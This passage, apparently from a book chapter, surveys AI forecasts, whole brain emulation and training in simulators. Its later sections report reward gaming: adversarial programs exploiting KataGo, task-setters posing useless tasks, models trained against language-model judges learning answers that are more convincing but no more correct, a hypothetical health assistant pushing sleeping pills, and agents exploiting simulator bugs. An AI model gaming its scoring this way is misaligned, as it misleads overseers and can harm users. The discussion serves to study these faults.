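With seven hard steps, this probability is a little over 20 per cent, which is unremarkable. With 20 steps it is about 1 per cent, and with 100 it is about 3 in 10 billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and at most one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. We can't use the calculation to work out how hard each step was. A planet that succeeds must pass every hard step in time, so a step that usually takes a trillion years leaves much the same record as one that usually takes ten billion.

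Which steps in evolution were improbable matters a great deal to anyone building AI. The origin of life or of complex cells may have been extremely unlikely, but programmers don't need to repeat either. The evidence from octopuses and crows covers much of the later evolution of intelligence, which is more relevant to their work. The evolutionary argument is therefore moderately good support for the view that engineers can build intelligence, but a poor basis for estimating how much computing power they would need.

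### How the old forecasts turned out

Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated when computers would match the brain. Moravec predicted in 1998 that cheap machines with enough power would be available in the 2020s. He was right about the hardware. In 2022, a graphics card for about $1,600 came close to his figure of 10^14 operations a second. Bostrom's predictions were also close. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10^14 as early as 2004 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024, and it passed those speeds in 2005 and 2018.

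Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain by about 2020. He estimated that power at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by multiplying 10^14 connections by 200 calculations a second each. By 2020, a graphics card in that price range performed about 3 × 10^13 calculations a second, several hundred times too few. But 200 times a second is much too high a firing rate. If each connection performs one calculation a second, the brain performs 10^14, and his prediction was only a few years early.

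Bostrom guessed that by 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns for engineers to copy its methods, but they still don't. He also doubted backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each parameter of a neural network affects the error, because it seemed to work only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. Engineers now use it to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and the progress has come from backpropagation and faster chips.

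Kurzweil's best-known prediction, human-level AI by 2029, could still come true. It looks much less foolish than it did ten years ago, though Genewein and colleagues don't consider current models general enough.

Moravec expected ability to follow hardware because he thought limited computing power explained why AI had seemed to stand still. Computers became far cheaper between the 1960s and the late 1980s, but AI researchers moved from $10 million supercomputers to $10,000 workstations, so their computing power stayed at about a million instructions a second, which he compared to an insect's brain. The success of backpropagation on fast chips suggests that he was largely right about that period. But hardware alone wasn't enough, since one desktop graphics card now roughly matches his estimate of the human brain's computing power, and nobody can make it think like a person.

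### Marble without a plan

Winfield objected to such forecasts because he thought computing power alone wasn't enough, just as 150,000 tons of marble isn't enough to build a cathedral without a design, tools and skill. He thought AI would also need new theories of intelligence, of development, and of how minds depend on bodies, so he ruled out robots more intelligent than humans by 2029 or even 2049.

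This is a good objection to predicting the date of human-level AI from a graph of chip speeds. It is weaker against machine learning, because training uses computation to produce programs that nobody knows how to write. Nobody chose the parameters of GPT-4 by hand, for example. To that extent, more computing power can help produce the design.

People still have to choose the network's structure, the training data and what counts as success, and a bad choice can waste any amount of computation. Winfield's confidence about dates was also based partly on AI systems that were each good at one thing, such as playing Go or translating. A language model that translates, writes software and proves theorems doesn't fit that description. But the problem he considered most important, learning something and applying it to completely different problems, has not been solved.

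## Simulating a brain

Nobody has emulated a human brain yet. Researchers have tried to emulate only the brains of small animals and parts or simplified versions of larger brains.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations, as Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom did in their 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. A simulation in this narrow sense produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, while an emulation produces them by going through the same internal steps, at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it didn't.

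### From tissue to a running program

1. Record the living brain. Researchers watch as many neurons as they can while the animal senses and acts, often using a protein that glows when a neuron is active. This has to come first, because scanning destroys the brain.
2. Preserve and scan the tissue. They fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick (a hair is about 80,000) and photograph every slice with an electron microscope.
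3. Trace the wiring. Software follows each neuron's branches from slice to slice and marks the synapses, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
4. Give each cell and connection a behaviour. The model needs equations for what a neuron does with its inputs, and numbers to put into them.
5. Run the model, preferably in a simulated body, so that its actions change what it senses next.
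6. Check it against the living animal. A good model should predict recordings that nobody used to build it, and should react as the animal does when an experimenter switches a neuron off.

No simulation would match the original brain for long, because small errors grow. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting differences no larger than those between repeated trials with the same brain.

Opinions differ most on the fourth step, because nobody knows how much biology the equations must include. The roadmap lists levels of detail, each adding to the one before.

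| What the program keeps track of | FLOP/s to run a human brain in real time |
|---|---|
| average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 |
| voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10^22 |
| concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 |
| concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10^26 |
| how proteins join into larger complexes | 10^27 |
| where in the cell each complex is | 10^30 |

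Most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap expected an emulation to need a level of detail somewhere between individual spikes and small molecules, a range across which the required computing power varies ten-million-fold. The roadmap's figure for spikes is higher than Carlsmith's 10^15 mainly because the program updates every synapse at every time step. Hardware fast enough for the spike level already exists. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical speed of xAI's Colossus cluster, as first built with 100,000 chips, at over 10^20 FLOP/s. The next, more detailed level would take about a hundred such clusters.

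### A worm with 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. John White and colleagues published the wiring diagram of its nervous system in 1986, after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand on printed photographs. Forty years later, no model does everything the worm does, although an ordinary home computer is powerful enough to run such a model.

The models have improved. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a worm that can crawl. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, represents 136 of the neurons in fine detail and puts them in a simulated body, which zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. Real worms also learn which smells go with food, seek a preferred temperature, sleep, and search for mates. Zanichelli and colleagues describe several reasons why models haven't caught up:

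- Few of the worm's neurons have had their electrical properties measured. The BAAIWorm team checked its model neurons against recordings from five real ones and estimated the rest by grouping them with those five.
- Signals don't keep to the wiring. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The results often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch.
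- Two worms of the same age and sex may differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections, and it isn't clear how much this matters.
- Nobody has yet recorded even 90 per cent of a worm's neurons at once.

One could instead ignore the biology and train an artificial network on recordings of worm neurons. Simeon and colleagues (2024) did this with data from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 time steps ahead, each lasting 0.7 seconds. With their best-scaling design, doubling the data divided the error by about 1.57. Reaching 180 steps, or roughly two minutes, is nine times as far and would take about 30 times as much data (five doublings, since 1.57^5 is a little over 9), or some 8,400 worms. That may be feasible for a worm, but the result would be a simulation in the narrow sense and would not show how to copy one particular brain.

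### The fruit fly

An adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring diagram of a female fly's entire brain, with over 50 million synapses. Correcting the software's tracing by hand took 33 person-years.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this diagram into a running model the same year. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

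w(i, j) = s(i) × n(i, j) × W

Here n(i, j) is the number of synapses between neurons i and j in the diagram, and s(i) is +1 if neuron i excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. Another program had predicted these signs from the images. W is a single number for the whole brain, and the only one the team adjusted. The team set W so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends its feeding tube fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. The model then got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right, including which neurons a fly needs for feeding.

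That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it shows that wiring alone can explain a good deal. But the tests mostly covered feeding and grooming, which are close to reflexes. The model leaves out learning and hunger, and its neurons fire only when stimulated. There is little reason to expect the same success with behaviour that depends on a fly's memory or mood.

### The "uploaded" fly and the digital sphinx

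In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and starts to eat. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. The company also said it had "uploaded" a fly.

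Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. The company joined Shiu's brain model to existing models of the fly's visual system and body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons and the brain model computes a response. The system then uses the activity of a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from a fly's brain to its body to set the direction and speed of walking or trigger grooming. The team chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the body. The leg movements come from separate controllers trained to imitate real flies. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals. The visual model is "decorative" for now because it hardly affects behaviour.

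So the brain model helps determine when the fly turns or grooms, but not how it walks. To test how much a trained controller could do by itself, Brunton, Abe and colleagues gave a virtual fly the brain of a worm, which has no legs (*The digital sphinx*, 2026). They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They kept the worm's wiring fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a network that turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for six legs. The virtual fly walked very realistically.

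The journal eLife judged the evidence solid for the paper's basic point, that a model can produce the right behaviour without being a meaningful copy of anything. The reviewers objected that Brunton and colleagues say a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, but didn't test one. Worms wriggle and flies step rhythmically, so the worm's wiring may have contributed a useful rhythm. One reviewer asked how anyone would have found out from the results that the model was meaningless if it had contained a fly's brain.

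The obvious check is to scramble the wiring and see whether the behaviour gets worse. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), whose visual model Eon used, did a similar test. They took the wiring from part of the fly's visual system and trained the unknown connection strengths to detect motion. The model's neurons responded much as real ones do, and this similarity depended strongly on the right wiring. Eon has published no such comparison for its virtual fly. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to this virtual body in the same way might produce a walking fly. Shiu told the magazine that it was fair to say the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

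Eon's fly is a useful demonstration, and its brain model has passed real tests, but walking is the weakest evidence of emulation in the video. Better data on the body should help. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, of how the fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. The map suggests that many local circuits share control of behaviour, which is a problem for any model that contains only the brain.

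### A cubic millimetre of mouse

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published its study of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The sample was about 0.2 per cent of the brain and contained some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The team had recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse was alive, so others can compare what a neuron did with how it was connected. But by January 2025 people had fully corrected the tracing of only about 1,700 of the neurons' long output fibres.

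Correcting the tracing also accounts for most of the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for the images and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At $100 each, the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and the 86 billion in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva, so the same methods would cost more. The newest software makes far fewer mistakes, which could greatly reduce these costs.

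The largest piece of human brain scanned in this detail is also about a cubic millimetre, or less than a millionth of the whole. Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the scan in 2024. It contains about 16,000 cells, of which experts had fully checked 104, taking more than 3.5 hours for each. At that pace, checking a whole brain would take 150 million person-years. Scanning a whole brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, and the images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

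### Human-sized models on supercomputers

Some simulations already have as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and colleagues ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Since no human wiring diagram exists, they used brain scans to estimate how likely small blocks of tissue are to connect to each other, then chose individual connections at random using those probabilities. They adjusted the model until it matched a volunteer's brain scans. Those scans average over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time, so very different circuits could fit them equally well. The model also has far fewer synapses than a human brain, whose outer layer alone has roughly 164 trillion.

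In November 2025, researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a model of an entire mouse cortex, run on the Fugaku supercomputer. It has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, far fewer than Lu's model, but each neuron is much more detailed. Its wiring is also based on statistics about brain regions and cell types, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse. Both projects are evidence of what computers can run, though neither model is a copy of any animal's brain.

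### What the Human Brain Project promised

The best-known attempt to simulate a brain began in 2005, before the necessary data existed, when the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland to build a detailed model of rodent cortex. In a 2009 talk he said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union made his larger plan, the Human Brain Project, one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade.

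In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. The project then changed its leadership and moved towards building shared tools. It ended in 2023 without producing a simulated human brain, after spending about €600 million, about €400 million of it from the EU. It did produce a detailed atlas of the human brain, a data and computing platform called EBRAINS, new kinds of brain-inspired computer, and models of individual patients' brains for planning epilepsy surgery.

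Blue Brain's simulation reached 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, with 14.2 billion synapses. The team had no wiring diagram, so their software placed model neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected them where their branches came close, and then removed connections until the densities looked right. The simulated activity resembled real recordings in several ways, but Zanichelli and colleagues point out that other settings might have produced the same activity, so the resemblance doesn't show that the circuit is correct. A reviewer of the digital sphinx calls Blue Brain a failed mega-project and a warning that more detail doesn't automatically bring more insight.

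### Why measuring is harder than computing

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a whole mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s, which a single modern chip can provide, and one to two terabytes of memory, which would take several chips. A laboratory with a modest budget could therefore run such a model today if it had the parameter values, which a wiring diagram doesn't supply.

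The first gap is the strength of each connection, because an electron microscope shows that a synapse exists but not how strong it is. A synapse's size is a useful clue. Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that bigger synapses in one part of the mouse cortex are reliably stronger, but it is unknown whether this holds throughout the brain.

Electron microscope images also show almost none of the slower chemical signalling between neurons. Besides the fast signals at synapses, neurons release substances that act more slowly and change how whole circuits respond, for example when an animal is hungry or frightened. Even the worm has at least 461 matching pairs of such signals and receptors. Mouse brains contain 500 to 850 different peptides (small protein fragments), about half of which are the kind neurons use as signals.

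A scan also captures the brain at a single moment, so it contains the results of past learning but not the rules by which synapses change after new experiences. Without those rules, an emulated person could remember her childhood but forget this morning's conversation, like the patients without a hippocampus in the previous section.

Recording a living brain can fill some of these gaps, but it can't always show how strongly each input affects a neuron. Suppose a neuron has two inputs that always fire together, and their combined effect is 10. The strengths could be 9 and 1, or 5 and 5, and no recording would distinguish them. Silencing the first input would, because the response would be 1 in the first case and 5 in the second. Researchers can do experiments like this on worms and flies by adding genes that make neurons respond to light. In mice, light reaches only the outer millimetre or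 so of the brain, and in people the genetic changes alone rule out the method. For large brains, researchers would have to infer what each neuron does from how it looks, using rules learned from small animals. Nobody has shown that this works for any whole brain.

### What a working emulation would be worth

An emulation of a human brain would be a human-level mind with the memories, skills and faults of the person whose brain it copied. The owners of a good engineer's emulation could make a thousand copies of it in an afternoon. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* discusses the hope that copies of trusted people could supply the human judgement needed as more powerful AI arrives.

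They could also speed it up, though perhaps not at first. At the speed of Lu's model, an hour of thought would take three to five days. To think ten times as fast as a person, the model would have to run at least 650 times faster, and links between chips are already one of the main constraints.

The copy would not be a better thinker than the original, which is why Chalmers doubts that emulation is an extendible method. But researchers could do experiments on a copy that are impossible with a living brain. They could add neurons, test the copy, and go back to the saved version if it got worse. Progress would probably be slow, because they wouldn't understand most of what they were changing. There would also be serious objections to treating what may be a person this way.

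### The surest route, or merely the slower one?

The case for emulation as the surest route is that human brains produce human intelligence, so a good enough copy would too, without requiring a new discovery. Scanning, tracing and recording are engineering problems, and the technology for all three has improved greatly. Researchers can now collect data from living neurons about a hundred times faster than in 2008. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists now think a human brain will eventually be emulated, though probably not for a few decades.

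Research on the worm weakens this case. Emulation was supposed to work without a theory of how brains think, but it still requires knowing which details matter. Researchers have had a complete wiring diagram of the worm's 302 neurons for 40 years and haven't settled that question. Copying every detail of a human brain would avoid it, but would require computing power approaching 10^30 FLOP/s and measurements that no instrument can make. Still, tools for recording and controlling many worm neurons at once are recent, so the slow start may be due more to the instruments than to a flaw in the idea.

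The case that other AI will arrive before brain emulation is mostly about speed and money. Zanichelli and colleagues, who want the field to grow, estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. A language model that is half as good as a person can already be sold, and the income helps pay for the next one, whereas a half-finished emulation of a person may be worth nothing except to neuroscientists.

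Both cases can be right, because one is about whether emulation would eventually work and the other is about whether it would come first. On present evidence, it looks very unlikely that anyone will emulate a human brain before human-level AI is built some other way. Emulation matters most if machine learning permanently stalls below human ability, because the brain would then be the only working design left to copy. If machine learning doesn't stall, AI systems may well build the first emulated human by doing the tracing and measuring that people can't afford.

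## Training minds in simulated worlds

Simulating a brain is hard because nobody has most of the necessary measurements. A chess simulation needs none, because people invented the rules and can write them all into a program. A learning system can then play as many games in that program as its owners can afford to run.

Simulators turn computing power into experience, which machines need in large amounts. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares a Florida teenager, who must log 50 hours of supervised driving before getting a licence, with the system that drives Waymo's robotaxis, which has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Simulated miles are cheap, and a simulated crash hurts nobody. The simulator also records exactly what happened, so it can score each attempt and return to the moment before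 a mistake as often as the developers like.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Its training had begun with records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, its successor, started from the rules and random moves, and learned entirely by self-play, that is, by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the loop:

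1. A neural network takes a position as its input. It produces a probability p for each possible move, and a value v that predicts the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).
2. A search program tries out 1,600 continuations. It favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. The share of tries that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually much better than p.
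3. The program chooses a move according to π, does the same for the other side, and carries on to the end of the game. The rules then give the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Training moves p closer to π and v closer to z, and the improved network plays the next games.

The quantity that training reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), summed over the possible moves a

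plus a small penalty for large parameters. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 90 per cent and move B 10 per cent, but B keeps turning out better, so the search spends 400 tries on A and 1,200 on B. The search probabilities are then 25 and 75 per cent. The second term starts at about 1.75 and falls to its minimum of 0.56 when the network's probabilities match them. If the network had also predicted a slight advantage of 0.2 for a player who went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers the prediction.

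The network therefore learns to guess immediately what the search needed 1,600 tries to find, and the next search starts from better guesses. Most of the playing strength still comes from search. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the final network scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it just played the move it rated highest, so without search it would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the full system.

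Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied almost the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They called the program AlphaZero and described it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

| Program and game | Games of self-play | Training time | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | about 3 days | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee Sedol |
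| AlphaGo Zero with a larger network, Go | 29 million | about 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

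In human terms, AlphaZero trained for longer than its training times suggest, because 5,000 specialised chips generated its games in parallel. It played about 1,360 games of chess a second.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts at Go. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn. Unlike imitation, learning from results rewards moves that are better than the experts' own.

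### Why games suited the method

AlphaZero began with no knowledge of chess strategy, but it had what Silver and colleagues call "perfect knowledge of the game rules". It used the rules to work out the position after every move, recognise the end of a game, and score it. The simulator was therefore never wrong, and the result of each game was indisputable. Self-play also gave AlphaZero an opponent of the right standard at every stage, very weak at first and superhuman by the end.

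A business negotiation has none of these features. Nobody can write down its rules, a company can't replay it a million times, and the two sides may disagree for years about who did well out of it.

AlphaZero's training method carried over from one game to another much better than its skill did. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for shogi can't play Go well. AlphaZero is good evidence that computation can replace human teaching in a narrow field, but much weaker evidence that a single mind could learn everything this way.

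### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play, like AlphaZero, and plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary used less than 14 per cent of the computation that had gone into KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. The adversary wasn't good at Go, however, and amateurs beat it easily.

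The adversary's best strategy is to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surround it. KataGo fails to defend the ring before the adversary captures all of it with a single move. Searching further ahead helped only a little, since the adversary still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert player, used the same strategy without help from a computer and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and several other superhuman programs had the same weakness, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

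Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to repair the fault.

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the trap to its training. The new versions stopped losing to the original adversary, but a retrained adversary with a bigger ring won 56 per cent of games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo did a very long search.
- Tseng and colleagues put KataGo and an adversary through nine rounds of training against each other. A fresh adversary, with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, then won 81 per cent of games at a moderate search setting.
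- They trained a Go program with a completely different kind of network, a transformer, which is the design behind language models. It fell for the ring as well.

The third test makes it unlikely that the network's design was the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. A program whose only opponent has the same strength and habits may never see the positions that would expose its mistakes. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes a related fault. It compares self-play games with a perfect solver's evaluations and finds lost positions that the losing side went on to win because its opponent, the same program, missed the refutation. The training data then recorded these bad positions as good ones.

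KataGo is still superhuman against ordinary opponents. But beginners learn to defend the ring after a short explanation, while KataGo didn't learn to defend it reliably even after training on many examples. So a machine can be far better than people on average and still make blunders that no competent person would make, which matters a lot if somebody is looking for them.

### From games to mathematics and code

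A mathematics problem with a known answer is like a very short game with one player. A language model writes several attempts, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In a common version, training weights each attempt by its score minus the average score. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. Training on code works the same way, with automatic tests checking the programs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this training, without any solutions written by people, had raised one model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

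Unlike AlphaZero, the model didn't start from nothing, because it had already learned a lot from human text. It also lacked a well-matched opponent. If its eight attempts at a problem all fail or all succeed, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a certain kind of problem 1 per cent of the time has only about an 8 per cent chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right.

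Developers can try to restore the opponent by having one model set tasks for another. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) does this with software, and explains why progress may stall when it did not in chess and Go. The task-setter gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds rarely but not never. A capable enough task-setter can achieve this with tasks that teach the solver nothing useful. As a crude example, it could ask the solver to guess a random number from one to ten, which the solver would get right about a tenth of the time however long it trained. In chess, a player can't win by setting the opponent useless problems. The paper suggests limiting the self-play and tying the tasks firmly to real material.

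Most questions have no answer key, so developers often replace the checker with a language model that judges the answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measured the effect of training a model against such a judge. Before training, the judges accepted between 44 and 65 per cent of the wrong answers from models of three sizes. After one round of training, they accepted about 90 per cent, while the number of wrong answers had hardly changed. The new errors were tidy, fairly short, and arithmetically wrong. Other judges accepted them too. Of 255 answers that judges from three different families newly accepted, 117 were ones that none of them had accepted before.

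This is a worse form of the Go programs' problem. A Go program with a blind spot still has to win real games, whereas here the blind spot is in the scoring. This is a strong reason to doubt that self-play will work as well for history or management as it did for Go, unless somebody finds better judges. It is no obstacle in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work.

### Simulators that learn from video

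A neural network can learn to predict what a camera in a kitchen will show next, including how the view would change if someone opened a cupboard, even though nobody can write down the rules of a kitchen as they can for chess. This kind of network is called a world model. If its predictions are good enough, another system can practise inside it.

In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced a Google DeepMind model that turns a written description into a world a user can walk around in. The model produces 24 frames a second and stays consistent for a few minutes. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds* reports that it builds each frame from up to a minute of earlier ones, which is about 1,440 frames at that rate. A user can change the weather or add an animal halfway through. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* says the model supports minutes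 of interaction rather than hours, can't reproduce real places accurately, and often produces legible writing only if the description included the words. Android Central's *Google’s Genie 3 drops you into a 3D world you can explore* adds that the available actions are basic and that the model can't handle several agents at once.

For training, looks matter less than whether things behave properly. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, complain that models like Genie 3 still get the precise physics of objects wrong, and that many need several chips to run one scene. Their own system, Dreamer 4, is narrower and more exact. Its test was to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and a sequence of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The previous version, which *Mastering Diverse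 Domains through World Models* (2023) describes, had found diamonds without any human examples, but it played the actual game for up to 100 million steps. Dreamer 4 never touched the game while it was learning. It trained in three stages:

1. It learned to predict recorded video of people playing. Only a small part of the video needed a record of which keys the players had pressed.
2. It learned from the recordings which actions people take for a given task, and which situations earn a reward.
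3. It practised by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions, with the world model held fixed, and so could improve on the players in the recordings.

Dreamer 4 was the first system to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, and it used a hundredth of the data OpenAI used in an earlier attempt. Training in a simulated world would be most useful for robots, since a half-trained robot can damage itself and its surroundings.

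Predictions built on predictions tend to drift. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going badly wrong, only about 14 per cent of 20,000-step sequences would avoid such an error. Dreamer 4 partly avoids this problem by limiting the length of each practice run, which starts from a moment in a real recording, and using a learned estimate of the rewards that would come later. Training also penalises behaviour that departs too far from what people did in the recordings. This probably helps because the world model has seen little of what happens when a player does something very unusual, but it also makes very unusual behaviour harder to discover.

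Minecraft is also an easier world than ours because it is a computer program with fixed rules. According to Transformer's 2026 survey of the field, trying out actions in a world model before taking them still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. Companies have raised billions to change that, including one founded by Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist.

### The Era of Experience

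David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, put the general case for learning from experience in an essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They divide recent AI into periods. In the era of simulation, systems such as AlphaZero went far beyond people, but only in closed worlds with exact rewards. In the era of human data, language models became very broad by learning from what people had written, and gave up the ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect the next systems to combine the two, with four changes:

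- An agent would learn from one long stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of separate short conversations.
- It would act on the world and observe it directly, through software, instruments or robots, as well as exchanging text with people.
- Its rewards would come from measured consequences. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a science agent from the strength of the material it had designed.
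- It would plan by predicting what its actions will do, and needn't reason in the way that people do.

They argue for the last change with historical examples. A system that had learned to reason from human texts five thousand years ago might have explained events by spirits, and one that had learned three hundred years ago might have explained them by Newton's mechanics. Neither could have corrected the mistakes in those texts without testing its ideas against the world.

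Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then produced 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. This supports the claim that experience can supply more training data than people do. But a proof checker is as exact as the rules of Go, so AlphaProof belongs with the systems trained in simulators. A health assistant scored on sleep and heart rate would have a much less exact measure of success. It could raise its score by persuading people to take sleeping pills, and its owners would have to notice. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users adjust the mix of measurements as they see the results, which would help with faults that show up quickly.

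The proposal also gives up many of simulation's advantages. The real world runs at one speed and can't be restarted, and accidents there can hurt people. Many copies of an assistant can gather experience in parallel, as Waymo's cars do, but that doesn't shorten the wait for slow results.

### Learning the simulator's mistakes

A system trained in a simulator learns whatever works there, even if it depends on a programming error. In 2019, OpenAI researchers had simulated characters play hide-and-seek with movable boxes. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor and over the walls, because the program let them push a box while standing on it. A robot that learned to move this way would be useless in a real room. A system that searches harder for high scores will find more of these errors.

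One remedy is to vary the simulator. If friction, weights and delays differ from run to run, a trick that depends on one exact setting stops working, and the real world may look like just another variation. OpenAI trained a robot hand this way, also in 2019, and the real hand then solved a Rubik's cube. From the hardest starting positions, it succeeded about one time in five. Varying these settings doesn't help with effects that the simulator leaves out.

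Scientific discovery depends on such effects. By 1859, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, by an amount now put at 43 arcseconds a century. An agent trained in a simulator built on Newton's laws could become a superb navigator of the solar system, but however long it trained, it would never see this discrepancy, so it would have no reason to look for general relativity. It could still discover a lot, because nobody has worked out everything that follows from Newton's laws.

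When AlphaGo Zero appeared, Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reported hopes that learning from scratch would soon help with protein folding and drug design. DeepMind's AlphaFold later predicted the shapes of proteins extremely well, but it learned from structures that biologists had measured in laboratories over several decades, not from self-play.

### Can anything simulate the universe?

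Genewein and colleagues list "real time" among the limits on a superintelligence. If nobody can simulate a system precisely enough, an experiment on it takes as long as the real process does. They give weather, living organisms, economies and societies as examples of such systems.

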